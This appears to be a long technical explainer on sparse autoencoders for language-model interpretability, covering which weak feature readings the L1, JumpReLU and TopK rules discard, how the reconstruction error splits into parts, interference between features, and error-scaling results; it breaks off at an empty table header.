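# Does the weak feature activity that sparse autoencoders discard matter to the model?

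## What a sparse autoencoder discards, and by which rule

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that a person can interpret. SAEs are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a trained network computes its outputs. An SAE approximates an internal state of the model as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. The approximation always loses some of the original state, partly because the dictionary has no directions for it and partly because the SAE sets weak readings to zero even for directions in the dictionary. Whether these zeroed readings matter to the model depends first on which readings the SAE zeroes, and the common designs differ on that.

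### Features, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Between layers, it represents each token as an activation, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector has 512 dimensions in Pythia-70m, a small open model, and 2,048 in the larger Pythia-1B. Many SAEs work on the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

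A single number in the vector usually does not stand for one thing. Individual neurons respond in unrelated contexts, which researchers call polysemanticity. The usual hypothesis about the cause is *superposition*, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) defines as a model encoding more features than a layer has dimensions, by giving them directions that are not at right angles to each other. Here and below, a feature is a property that the model represents, such as Hebrew script or the Golden Gate Bridge, whether or not any SAE has found it. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) describes an activation as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a coefficient for how strongly the feature is present, plus a residual that the chosen features do not explain.

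A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Because nearly perpendicular directions overlap, two different mixtures of features could add up to the same vector, but sparsity can rule this out. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, adapt a result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If no activation contains more than K features, and no two directions overlap by as much as 1/(2K − 1), then each activation has only one decomposition into K or fewer features. They measure overlap with an inner product derived from the dictionary, not with the ordinary one. The limit on overlap is about 0.053 for ten features at a time and 0.005 for a hundred, so guaranteeing a unique decomposition requires directions much closer to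 perpendicular when a model uses many features at once.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder, the first half of an SAE, multiplies the activation x by a matrix and adds a bias, π(x) = W_enc x + b_enc. This gives one number, the pre-activation, for each latent. A latent is one learned entry in the SAE's dictionary. It is meant to match a feature of the model, but it may match none, or a blend of several, so *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate term "latent". The SAEs in that release, which are for Google's Gemma 3 models, have dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million latents.

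An activation function then sets most of the pre-activations to zero, and its output is f(x). The decoder computes the reconstruction x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec, where each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, usually scaled to length one. The error term is the original minus the reconstruction, x − x̂.

Training minimises a loss with two parts:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first is the squared length of the error term. S measures how far the code is from sparse, and λ sets the weight of S relative to the error. The natural choice for S is the number of active latents, whose average per token researchers call L0. But a count does not change when a latent's value moves slightly, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The early SAEs for language models therefore used the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the latents, which does have a slope. *Discovering Millions of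 Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still gives the L1 version as the textbook form, although its own SAEs for the Qwen3 models use a count in training.

### What the L1 penalty removes

Take a single feature of true strength g, with a direction perpendicular to all the others, so that nothing else affects its reading. The SAE has to pick a value a for the matching latent. Its contribution to the loss is

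(g − a)² + λ|a|.

For positive a the slope of this expression is −2(g − a) + λ, which equals zero at a = g − λ/2. If g is smaller than λ/2, the slope is positive everywhere above zero and the best value is zero itself. The optimum is therefore

a = max(0, g − λ/2).

A sparse autoencoder sets the reading of any feature weaker than λ/2 to zero. It subtracts λ/2 from the reading of any stronger feature, a systematic underestimate called shrinkage. Because the subtracted amount is constant, the weaker features that remain lose a larger share of their reading. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 10 loses 5% of its reading and a feature of strength 0.6 loses more than 80%.

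The formula for the cut-off depends on how a codebase writes the loss, which is easy to overlook when reading a coefficient from a configuration file. Some implementations divide the squared error by the dimension d of the activation and call the coefficient c. The loss is then (g − a)²/d + c|a|, the optimum is g − cd/2, and every feature weaker than cd/2 is set to zero. One set of SAEs for the residual stream of Pythia-70m used c = 0.002 with d = 512, so even this small coefficient gives a cut-off of 0.512. Whether that is high depends on how strong the features in that layer typically are. Zhu and colleagues put a factor of one half in front of the squared error, which makes the cut-off λ instead of λ/2.

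A trained SAE of this type has no explicit cut-off at λ/2. Its activation function, the ReLU, passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, but the encoder's bias can raise the effective cut-off by shifting weak pre-activations below zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) illustrates this with a toy latent whose pre-activation is high when its feature is present and low, though not always negative, when the feature is absent. A plain ReLU lets the low positive values through as false positives. Lowering the bias pushes them below zero, but it also subtracts the same amount from the pre-activation when the feature is present.

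### Separating the decision from the size

Shrinkage arises because a single number determines both whether a latent is active and how large it is. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, compute these separately. For each latent, their encoder produces a gate reading and a magnitude estimate. The gate is open only if its reading is above zero, and the magnitude is used only when the gate is open. The L1 penalty applies to the positive part of the gate reading, not to the magnitude. Since no gradient passes back through an on-off gate, an auxiliary loss also trains the gate readings to reconstruct the activation by themselves, through a frozen copy of the decoder.

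Gated SAEs largely removed shrinkage on a one-layer model and on Pythia-2.8B. Their reconstructions showed almost no bias in length, while those of the L1 baseline were systematically too short, increasingly so as λ rose. Gated SAEs also needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. Another remedy for shrinkage is to refit the magnitudes after training.

Neither remedy brings back a latent whose gate stays closed. In the version that Rajamanoharan and colleagues recommend, the gate and the magnitude share one direction up to a positive scale factor r. The gate opens when w·x + b_gate > 0. Multiplying both sides by r and then adding b_mag shows that this is equivalent to the magnitude reading, r(w·x) + b_mag, exceeding θ = b_mag − r·b_gate. A gated SAE with shared weights is therefore a threshold unit that outputs the full reading when it exceeds θ and zero otherwise.

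### A price per latent

The threshold unit is called JumpReLU. It returns a pre-activation z unchanged if z is greater than θ and returns zero otherwise. Each latent has its own θ, learned during training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs with a penalty on the number of active latents, which SAE designers had wanted to use from the start. On Gemma 2 9B, they found that the reconstructions were at least as good as those of rival designs at equal sparsity.

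When the penalty counts active latents, keeping a single feature's latent adds λ to the loss whatever its value, so the SAE can output the full g. Dropping the latent adds g² in squared error. The SAE therefore minimizes the loss by keeping the feature when g² > λ and dropping it otherwise. The cut-off is √λ, and values above it are not shrunk.

The threshold θ is hard to train directly because, for almost every input, no reading lies right at the threshold, so a tiny change in θ leaves the loss unchanged. The average loss over many inputs does vary with θ, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate its slope from the readings that fall inside a narrow window around θ. The threshold settles where, for readings exactly at θ, dropping the latent would raise the squared error by λ on average. For a single feature perpendicular to the others, this gives θ² = λ. Real latents have overlapping directions,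 so the increase in error varies from token to token, and the SAE drops some readings just below θ even though keeping them would have reduced the squared error by more than λ on that token.

JumpReLU is now the usual choice for large public releases. McDougall and colleagues use it throughout, with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from a target number of active latents per token. Their targets range from 10 to 150, so the same model at the same layer can have several published SAEs with different cut-offs. A feature that is active in one of them on a given token may be missing from another's output. The SAEs that He and colleagues trained have targets of 80 and 160.

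Raw thresholds are hard to compare even within one release, because the length of activation vectors can differ between layers by orders of magnitude. In a histogram in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the learned thresholds θ of the earlier Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B seem to rise with layer depth. Some or all of this rise may come from differences in vector length, so it does not show that the deeper SAEs discard a larger share of the activity. Interpreting a threshold requires comparing it with the latent's typical strength when active.

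### A budget per token

The TopK rule uses no sparsity penalty and no fixed threshold. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keep the k largest pre-activations on each token and set the rest to zero. This limits the number of active latents directly, so they train on squared error alone, without the penalty that causes shrinkage. To check that shrinkage was absent, they held the set of active latents fixed and searched for activation values that gave a better reconstruction. The improved values were higher on average in ReLU SAEs, as one would expect after shrinkage, but showed no such bias in TopK SAEs.

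TopK's cut-off is the k-th largest activation on each token, so it varies from token to token. TopK discards strong activations when many features are strongly active, and keeps weak ones when few are. Gao and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method, and they would prefer to constrain the average number of active latents.

BatchTopK pools a batch of b tokens and keeps the b × k largest activations, so a token with many large activations can use more than k latents and a token with few can use fewer (*Sparse but Wrong*, 2025). After training, the user replaces the ranking with a JumpReLU that has one threshold for all latents. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports different thresholds for two models under the same budget, an average of 32 latents per token. The study set each threshold at the smallest activation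 that BatchTopK still selected, averaged over held-out batches. The thresholds were between 0.783 and 0.787 for the three SAEs trained on a standard model, and between 0.741 and 0.743 for those trained on its adversarially trained counterpart.

Zhu and colleagues derive these rules from one step of a standard algorithm for sparse coding, the classical problem of approximating an input well with few of a given set of directions. The step starts from zero. With an L1 penalty it becomes a shifted ReLU, with a penalty on the number of active directions it becomes a JumpReLU, and with a fixed limit on that number it becomes TopK. This single step gives the exact answer when the directions are perpendicular, which is why the derivations above are so simple. When the directions overlap, it gives only an approximation, and the encoder's learned weights have to make up for the steps not taken.

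### Four features, one activation

Suppose an activation contains four perpendicular features of strength 2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, and the SAE has a perfect latent for each. Because the features are perpendicular, the total squared error is the sum of the squared errors for each feature.

| Rule | Reported values | Squared error | Share due to shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 1 | 1.5, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
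| L0, λ = 0.25 | 2, 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Top-1 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Top-2 | 2, 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.17 | 0 |

The L1 and L0 settings have the same cut-off, 0.5, and lose the same two weak features. The L1 error is four times as large because three quarters of it comes from underestimating features that the SAE kept. Attributing the whole error of an L1-trained SAE to lost weak features would therefore greatly overstate how much weak activity it discards.

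Top-1 has the largest error, mostly because it discards the feature of strength 0.8, which the L0 rule keeps. If the only features present had strengths of 0.3 and 0.1, the L0 rule would discard both, while Top-1 would keep the 0.3. A feature therefore counts as "weak" under a threshold if it is below a fixed level, and under a budget if it is outranked by other features on the same token.

The features of strength 0.4 and 0.1 are examples of sub-threshold activity. In such cases a feature is really but weakly present, and the SAE has a latent for it but sets that latent to zero on this input. We assume in this example that both features are real, but in a trained SAE nobody can tell from the pre-activation whether a weak feature is really present.

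### Readings below zero

ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK, as SAEs normally use them, also return only positive values or zero. If the second feature in the example had a coefficient of −0.8, all three would return zero for this strong reading at any setting because it is negative, which would add 0.64 to the squared error.

Zhu and colleagues object that many meaningful directions represent opposite concepts at their two ends, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment. Their AbsTopK method keeps the k activations with the largest absolute value, along with their signs. They show a latent that is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. An SAE that allows only nonnegative activations needs two latents to represent both ends of such a direction, or it loses one of them.

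A sparse autoencoder can avoid this loss by using two latents. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) works out a toy case in which the input is one signed number that is rarely zero. The best non-negative code represents it with two latents that have opposite directions, one for each sign. In the earlier example, such a partner latent would read +0.8 and clear the threshold. One therefore has to check whether the dictionary contains a partner before counting a large negative reading as discarded.

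Two designs from 2026 keep both signs by using thresholds instead of a budget. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) extends the gated SAE so that one latent can represent a positive or negative amount of its direction. Across three sites in each of two models, 4% to 77% of latents had enough activity on both sides to calibrate them separately. But in this design and the others compared, the two sides seldom formed a pair of opposites that a person could name. A negative value on a latent for "pressure too high" is therefore weak evidence that the model represents "pressure too low".

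Hu and colleagues give each latent two learned thresholds, one on either side of zero, and call the result BiJumpReLU. On language models it left between 2.8% and 4.8% of the variance in the activations unexplained, less than any of the other designs they trained. They fixed TopK at 50 active latents but let training determine the sparsity of the threshold designs, so some of the advantage over TopK may come from the number of active latents. Both 2026 designs recover strong negative readings, but they still have a dead zone around zero, where they discard weak readings of either sign.

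### The case for a cut-off

The argument for discarding weak readings is that many of them are false. A latent can show a small positive pre-activation when its feature is absent, for instance because of interference from other active features whose directions overlap with its own. A threshold can remove these false readings. Hu and colleagues prove that it can do so with exact reconstruction, provided that the weakest real feature exceeds the worst possible interference by a sufficient margin. If at most ten features are active, all positive, with overlaps of at most 0.01 and strengths of at most 2, the theorem requires every real feature to be stronger than 0.38. In the four-feature example, the 0.4 would just qualify and the 0.1 would not. The theorem assumes this margin exists. If a model uses features at all strengths down to zero, no threshold can remove the false readings and keep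 all the real ones.

The usual training loss also doesn't measure how a dropped component affects the model's later computation. It measures squared distance, so dropping a component of length 0.4 adds 0.16 to the loss whether the later layers amplify that component or ignore it. McDougall and colleagues give a few of their SAEs a short extra round of training that also penalises changes in the model's predictions, but most SAEs get their thresholds from reconstruction and sparsity alone. A component can therefore improve reconstruction too little to justify the loss of sparsity and still change the model's output. This leaves open whether the activity below the cut-off is noise or something the model uses.

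## Separating weak feature activity from the rest of the error

Weak feature activity is only one part of the error term. In the four-feature example, every feature had a perfect latent, so the whole error was weak activity, apart from shrinkage. In a real model, the error also includes features without a latent, components that no sparse code can fit, and mistakes by the SAE. A large error is therefore not evidence that an SAE discards much weak feature activity.

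### Five parts of the error

Suppose an activation is a sum of features, each with a strength g and a direction v, plus a dense component. A dense component varies along so many directions at once that no small set of latents can describe it. Leaving the constant decoder bias aside, the error term is

x − x̂ = Σ_zeroed g·v + Σ_active (g − a)·v + Σ_missing g·v + dense − introduced

The sum over zeroed latents is the sub-threshold activity. In the sum over active latents, a is the value the SAE computes, and the sum is shrinkage when a is systematically too low. Missing features are those with no latent in the dictionary. Introduced error is anything the SAE adds that is not in the activation, either because a latent fires without its feature or because its direction blends several features. In the table's example, all five parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up.

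| Part | Example | Squared length | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-threshold activity | Strength 0.4, latent set to zero | 0.16 | Lower threshold or larger budget |
| Shrinkage | Strength 2, latent reports 1.8 | 0.04 | Refitting the active values |
| Missing feature | Strength 0.6, no latent | 0.36 | Larger dictionary |
| Dense component | Length 0.7 | 0.49 | A separate, non-sparse term |
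| Introduced error | Latent fires at 0.3 without its feature | 0.09 | Better encoder or different L0 |

The total is 1.14, and sub-threshold activity accounts for 14% of it. Real directions overlap, so the parts can cancel or reinforce each other, and their shares may not add up to 100%. The split also depends on the dictionary. A feature missing from an SAE with 16,000 latents may have a latent in an SAE with a million, where the same weak activity counts as sub-threshold.

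Published methods of dividing the error do not always isolate weak activity. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) divides the error into dense, missing and introduced terms. By the paper's equations, the introduced term also includes shrinkage and readings that the autoencoder sets to zero.

Shrinkage can be large in an SAE with an L1 penalty. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that magnitudes were about 25% too low at an L0 of about 22. But a short reconstruction does not prove shrinkage, because an SAE that gave every active latent the correct magnitude and dropped the rest would also produce one. Engels and colleagues found that the reconstructions of Gemma Scope SAEs, which use JumpReLU, were about 10% shorter than the original activations. A vector 10% shorter has 81% of the original squared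 length. If there is no shrinkage and the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction, the dropped components make up the other 19%.

### Too small a budget corrupts the latents that remain

Introduced error is the hardest part to separate from weak activity, because discarding too much activity can cause it. *Sparse but Wrong* shows this in toy models whose true features are known. The smallest has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each present on 40% of inputs, so an input has two on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions exactly. A second SAE, with an L0 of 1.8, started from this correct solution, but training moved it away. One feature was positively correlated with the other four, and the latents for those four each took on a component of it. When the correlation was negative, they took on a negative component.

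Mixing two features in one latent can reduce an SAE's reconstruction error. Suppose feature B, of strength 1, is present half the time that feature A is, and the SAE can use only A's latent. If that latent matches A's direction exactly, the SAE misses all of B whenever B is present, and the average squared error is 0.5. If the latent's direction also includes half of B, the SAE is off by 0.5 whether or not B is present, and the average squared error falls to 0.25, although the latent no longer represents A alone.

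The same thing happened in a toy model with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 5 reached a mean squared error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE built from the true directions with the same L0. *Sparse but Wrong* also proves that when L0 is below the true number, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error, so gradient descent will move away from it. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing, but many latents stayed correct, whereas an L0 of 5 affected all of them. Raising L0 from 2 to 11 during training still left many latents wrong, while lowering it from 20 produced the correct features.

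Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the evidence for these models is indirect. It comes from SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained at a range of L0 values on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The average overlap between pairs of decoder directions, which was lowest at the true L0 in the toy model, rose steeply in both language models once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers restricted to a few latents also performed best near an L0 of 200, on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks. The L0 targets in Gemma Scope 2 are all lower than this, and many other public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

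On Gemma 2 2B, the overlap stays nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so the measure can rule out values that are clearly too low but cannot identify the best one. The figure of 200 is therefore not a count of the features in a typical activation. Still, the result changes how to interpret a zeroed latent in a very sparse SAE, because the latent may represent a mixture of features, and other latents may already have restored part of the lost feature in the reconstruction, in the wrong amounts. Lowering the threshold after training would recover more of the zeroed activations but leave the mixed directions unchanged.

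### A weak reading is not a weak feature

Even with a perfect dictionary, the pre-activation of a latent does not give the strength of its feature. The encoder takes the inner product of the activation with the latent's encoder direction w, and every feature that overlaps with w contributes:

reading of latent i = g_i (w_i·v_i) + Σ_j≠i g_j (w_i·v_j) + bias + overlap with the dense component

If a feature of strength 10 has a direction that overlaps with w by 0.05, it adds 0.5 to the latent's reading even when the latent's own feature is absent. If the overlap is −0.05, it subtracts 0.5, which completely cancels the latent's own feature when that feature has strength 0.5.

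Many small overlaps have a similar effect. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B, typically overlap by about 0.021 (1/√2304). If 100 features of strength 2 are active, each shifts a reading up or down by about 0.042. Together they shift it by about 0.42, because the sum of random contributions grows with the square root of their number. A feature of strength 0.4 would then often give a reading between 0 and 0.8. If the features for 16,000 other latents were absent, more than 1,800 of those latents would still exceed a threshold of 0.5 by chance. An SAE that keeps only 100 latents per token must therefore use higher thresholds or learn directions with less interference.

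Trained SAEs do learn such directions to some extent. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) split the reading of an active latent into its response to its own direction, the contributions of other active latents, the bias and its overlap with the error term. They found that in SAEs with tied weights, where each latent's encoder and decoder directions are the same, training selectively reduces the overlap between latents that fire together. SAEs with separate encoder weights and biases can compensate in other ways and keep more of the overlap. The random-direction estimate is therefore a guide to the size of the problem but doesn't predict it for a particular SAE.

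The same split suggests a better way to estimate a zeroed feature's activity. Part of its latent's reading comes from the active latents, which the SAE has already accounted for. Subtracting the reconstruction and projecting the remaining error onto the latent's direction removes most of that contribution. The projection still includes contributions from missing features, dense components and other weak features that overlap with the direction.

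A latent may also be silent even though its feature is not weak. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) distinguishes inactive latents, whose encoder direction is roughly perpendicular to the activation, from "suppressed" latents, whose pre-activation is clearly negative. Negative interference from strong features could suppress a latent even when its own feature is present. For SAEs without a learned threshold, the boundary between the two groups is a pragmatic choice, because the space has so many nearly perpendicular directions that there is no sharp line between inactive latents and weakly aligned ones.

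### Adding the readings back overshoots

An obvious way to recover the lost activity is to skip the threshold, multiply every reading by its latent's direction and add up the results. With tied weights and no bias, this sum is

Σ_i (d_i·x) d_i = D Dᵀ x,

where the columns of D are the m latent directions, each of length one. The diagonal entries of D Dᵀ add up to m. If the directions spread evenly over all d dimensions, no dimension gets more than any other, so D Dᵀ must equal m/d times the identity matrix. The sum is then m/d times the activation.

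Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, give a simple example. An activation of length 1 along one of them has readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying each reading by its direction and adding the results gives a vector of length 1.5 in the same direction as the activation, which matches the ratio 3/2. The two negative readings come entirely from overlap between the directions, but they add 0.5 to the length.

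For 16,384 latents in 2,304 dimensions, the ratio is 7.1. Keeping only the positive readings halves it to about 3.6, because positive and negative readings contribute equally in an evenly spread dictionary, but this does not remove the interference. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) points out that a ReLU stops negative interference from cancelling positive interference, which leaves a systematic upward drift.

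A vector 7.1 times too long misses the activation by 6.1 times the activation's length, so its squared error is 37 times the activation's squared length. For the positive-only version, the squared error is about 6.5 times the squared length. Replacing the activation with zero would give a squared error equal to the squared length, so both restorations are worse than deleting the activation. The exact factor will differ in trained SAEs, which have untied weights, biases that push weak readings down, and unevenly spread directions. But if a model behaves badly after someone adds back raw readings, the overshoot may be the cause, and the result is weak evidence about whether the weak features matter.

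Weak readings therefore need refitting before anyone restores them. Refitting chooses new values for the zeroed latents together so that their sum comes as close as possible to the error term. This removes the double counting, but a refit can match the error even when its directions don't correspond to features. Any 2,304 linearly independent directions can reproduce every vector in a 2,304-dimensional space exactly, and even 230 random directions capture about 10% of the squared length of an arbitrary error. A refit is evidence for weak features only if it uses few latents and recovers more of the error than the same number of suitable control directions do.

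### How small parts can add up

The argument that weak activity matters depends on how many small components there are. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, describe an activation with two parts. One is a stable cue along a single direction, such as the word "wait" in a model's written reasoning. The other is a random component of typical length b, spread evenly over n other directions, which represents the many ways of phrasing the same reasoning. They assume a perfect dictionary of perpendicular directions, so any loss comes only from the sparsity rule.

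The n entries of the spread-out component have a typical size of b/√n, which is 0.1 when b = 3 and n = 900. An L1 penalty with λ = 1 has a cut-off of 0.5, five times the typical entry, so almost every entry becomes zero. Ma and colleagues prove a theorem that implies the expected squared length of what survives is at most 0.000005, out of an original 9. The same penalty reduces a cue of strength 2 to 1.5, so the SAE keeps most of the cue but loses a component that is longer than the cue. A JumpReLU with the same threshold also removes nearly all of the spread-out component, because it too applies the threshold to each entry separately.

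A budget rule gives a milder result in this example. If TopK chose by absolute size and had ten places left for the 900 small entries, it would keep the ten largest, which hold about 9% of the squared length. With 50 places, it would keep about 30%. In practice, stronger features compete for those places. Ma and colleagues prove that for a fixed budget, the captured share shrinks towards zero as n grows.

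Whether the loss matters to the model depends on the weights in later layers. Small entries can have a large joint effect, but only when those weights match their pattern. For example, a neuron with an input weight of 1/30 on each of the 900 directions has a weight vector of length one. If every entry of the component is +0.1, the neuron receives 900 × 0.1/30 = 3, the full length of the component. If the entries have random signs, it receives only about 0.1.

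A weak point in this argument is that the lost component may not consist of 900 weak features. If the same pattern of 900 entries recurred on many inputs, it would amount to a single direction, and an SAE could learn one latent for it. The component therefore stays lost only if its pattern keeps changing. In that case it is hard to tell whether it is 900 weak features or one dense component, because the vector is the same either way. It would be sub-threshold activity only if the 900 directions had separate meanings.

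The experiments by Ma and colleagues support their theory only indirectly. Across 22 combinations of models, layers and datasets, they picked latents that were much more active on reasoning text than on other text. Between 45% and 90% of these became active when they inserted a few associated words into non-reasoning text. One would expect this if SAEs keep verbal cues and lose the more varied activity around them. But they did not measure the lost activity, and they call the value of their theory "motivational".

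### Why a network might ignore weak readings

The opposing argument starts from the fact that interference affects the model's later layers as well as SAEs. These layers read the same overlapping directions as the encoder, so they receive the same kind of false readings. If they did not suppress the false readings, errors would build up from layer to layer.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs networks that compute with overlapping features. One network determines whether both features in each possible pair are present, using far fewer neurons than there are pairs. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and fires if at least two of them are present. To compute whether features A and B are both present, a later layer averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both. Some of these neurons fire because of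 other features, but averaging keeps the resulting error small if few features are present. For deep networks, Hänni and colleagues add layers for "error correction".

Two ReLU neurons are enough for a simple form of error correction. The expression

2·ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.75)

returns 0 for any reading up to 0.25 and 1 for any reading of 0.75 or more. It turns a false reading of 0.1 into zero and restores a feature that reads 0.9 to full strength. It would also delete a real feature of strength 0.1. If a language model works this way, it ignores much of what an SAE ignores, and the zeroed readings have little effect on its output.

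However, the theory assumes part of this conclusion. The features in these constructed networks are either present or absent, so a small reading can only be noise. A model that represents degrees, such as mild and strong sentiment, would lose information by deleting small values. There is also no reason for the SAE's threshold to match the network's. If the SAE's threshold is 0.5 and the network only suppresses readings below 0.25, the network still uses the activity in between.

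Training can also produce a network that limits interference without singling out weak readings for deletion. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) examines a toy network that computes the ReLU of 100 sparse features. When a single feature was active, the network's output followed a ReLU with a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1. The paper attributes the lower slope to interference, since scaling down every output reduces the leakage into the many inactive features. The lower slope shrinks weak and strong inputs by the same proportion, so an input of 0.1 still produces an output of about 0.08 rather than zero.

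Language models are predicted to react more to a push along one feature's direction than to an equally large push spread over many features. In a 2024 research note on GPT-2, Stefan Heimersheim reasons that perhaps 100 of some 20,000 features are active in an activation, and that a random push adds a little noise to very many of the inactive ones, each of which stays below the level at which the network reacts. He later became less confident in the note's comparison of directions after finding problems with the random baseline.

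In June 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim provided better evidence in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They pushed activations in six language models along pairs of directions and along mixtures of each pair. Small pushes had little effect, a pattern called an activation plateau. They fitted an exponent p to the size of push that produced a large response. If p = 2, only the pushes' overall size and direction-specific weights matter, and no set of features has special status. A value above 2 means that the network responds more to pure feature directions than to mixtures. They found p ≈ 2.3 for directions that separate matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". SAE decoder directions gave smaller values that were still above 2, while random directions gave about 2.

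The exponent supports noise suppression but suggests that it is mild. In the fitted formula, a push spread evenly over n equally sensitive, perpendicular directions must be n^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as a push along one of them to have the same effect. With p = 2.3, this is about 1.05 for two directions and 1.6 for 900. If the network reacted only to the largest component, the push over 900 directions would have to be 30 times as long. Going from pairs of directions to 900 is a long extrapolation, and the experiment added components instead of removing existing weak ones. Taken at face value, though, the result gives little reason to assume that a long component is harmless just because it consists of small parts.

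### What each case predicts

Both cases can hold in different parts of a network, depending on whether a layer adds up the weak components before or after it applies a cut-off. The neuron with 900 inputs adds first, so it receives a total of 3 if the entries match its weights, and a cut-off of 0.25 would not remove that. A layer that applies the cut-off to each feature first would set every entry of 0.1 to zero, leaving nothing to add. The table applies only if the researcher has isolated the weak components and refitted their values.

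| Intervention | If small parts add up | If the network suppresses weak readings |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one weak component | Almost no change in output | Almost no change in output |
| Remove all weak components together | Large change | Little change |
| Restore them at refitted values | Output largely recovers | Little to recover |
| Add random vectors of the same length instead | Much less recovery | Little effect either way |

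Deleting latents one at a time cannot settle the question, because we would expect almost no change whether or not the weak activity matters. Replacing the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction cannot settle it either, because this also removes dense components and features the SAE has not learned, and it keeps any false content the SAE has introduced. If the replacement makes the model perform worse, some part of the error matters, but that part may not be the weak activity.

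## Measuring the size and predictability of the error

The usual measure of how much an SAE loses is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the average squared length of the error term divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than always returning the mean activation. FVU combines all five parts of the error into one number. Researchers have tried to learn more about the error by tracking how FVU changes as SAEs grow and by testing how much of the error they can predict from the activation itself.

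### A floor under the error

If the error consisted only of features missing from the dictionary, larger dictionaries should bring it close to zero. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on the activations of GPT-4 and fitted a curve to the results:

FVU = 0.09 + 0.056 · C^(−0.084)

Here C is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. As C grows, the second term shrinks and the constant 0.09 remains. The constant surprised the researchers because an arbitrarily large autoencoder can reconstruct its input perfectly. But the curve fit substantially worse without the constant.

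A second fit covers SAEs trained until they stopped improving, and includes the number of active latents k. Its constant is about 0.27 · k^(−0.085), or 0.20 for k = 32 and 0.18 for k = 128. These values are about twice the first fit's constant, although both fits describe SAEs for GPT-4. Each constant is an extrapolation to infinite size. Because the other term falls so slowly, a small change in the shape of the curve changes the constant a lot. The fits are therefore good evidence that some of the error shrinks very slowly with size, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much.

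Gao and colleagues suspect that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, some of which may be pure noise. To test this, they trained SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with 768 dimensions. The error fell in proportion to n^(−0.04), where n is the number of latents, compared with roughly n^(−0.26) for activations of similar dimension from GPT-2 small. At these rates, halving the error takes about 14 times as many latents for the GPT-2 small activations and about 33 million times as many for the random vectors. The error from a noise-like component would therefore look constant at any SAE size that anyone could train.

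Weak features could produce a floor too. A wider dictionary gives a TopK SAE more latents to choose from, but the SAE still uses only k of them per token. If 200 features are active on a token and k is 32, most are left out at any dictionary width, unless single latents come to represent combinations of features. If the constant came from features that missed the top k, it should fall as k rises. It does, but quadrupling k lowers it by only 11%. A long tail of very weak features would produce such a small drop, and so would noise, because both spread their squared length over many directions.

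### One direction can flatter the score

FVU weights each direction by its variance, so a single direction with enormous variance can dominate it. Many language models have such a direction because of *massive activations*, which are extreme values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, often the first token of a text. Other tokens attend to these positions, and the values vary little with the input.

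Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out how much this flatters an SAE. Let w be the share of the variance that lies along the dominant direction, and call everything outside it content. The two parts are perpendicular, so

FVU = w · FVU_dominant + (1 − w) · FVU_content.

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost exactly. In the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained, less than 0.3% of the total error lay along it. The first term is then close to zero, which leaves

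FVU_content ≈ FVU / (1 − w).

With w = 0.9, the content error is ten times the reported figure. An SAE with a reported FVU of 0.03 then explains 97% of the total variance but only 70% of the variance outside the one direction. The approximation held to within 0.2% on the models measured, all at a middle layer and with 64 active latents. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Share of dominant direction (w) | Reported FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
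|---|---|---|---|---|
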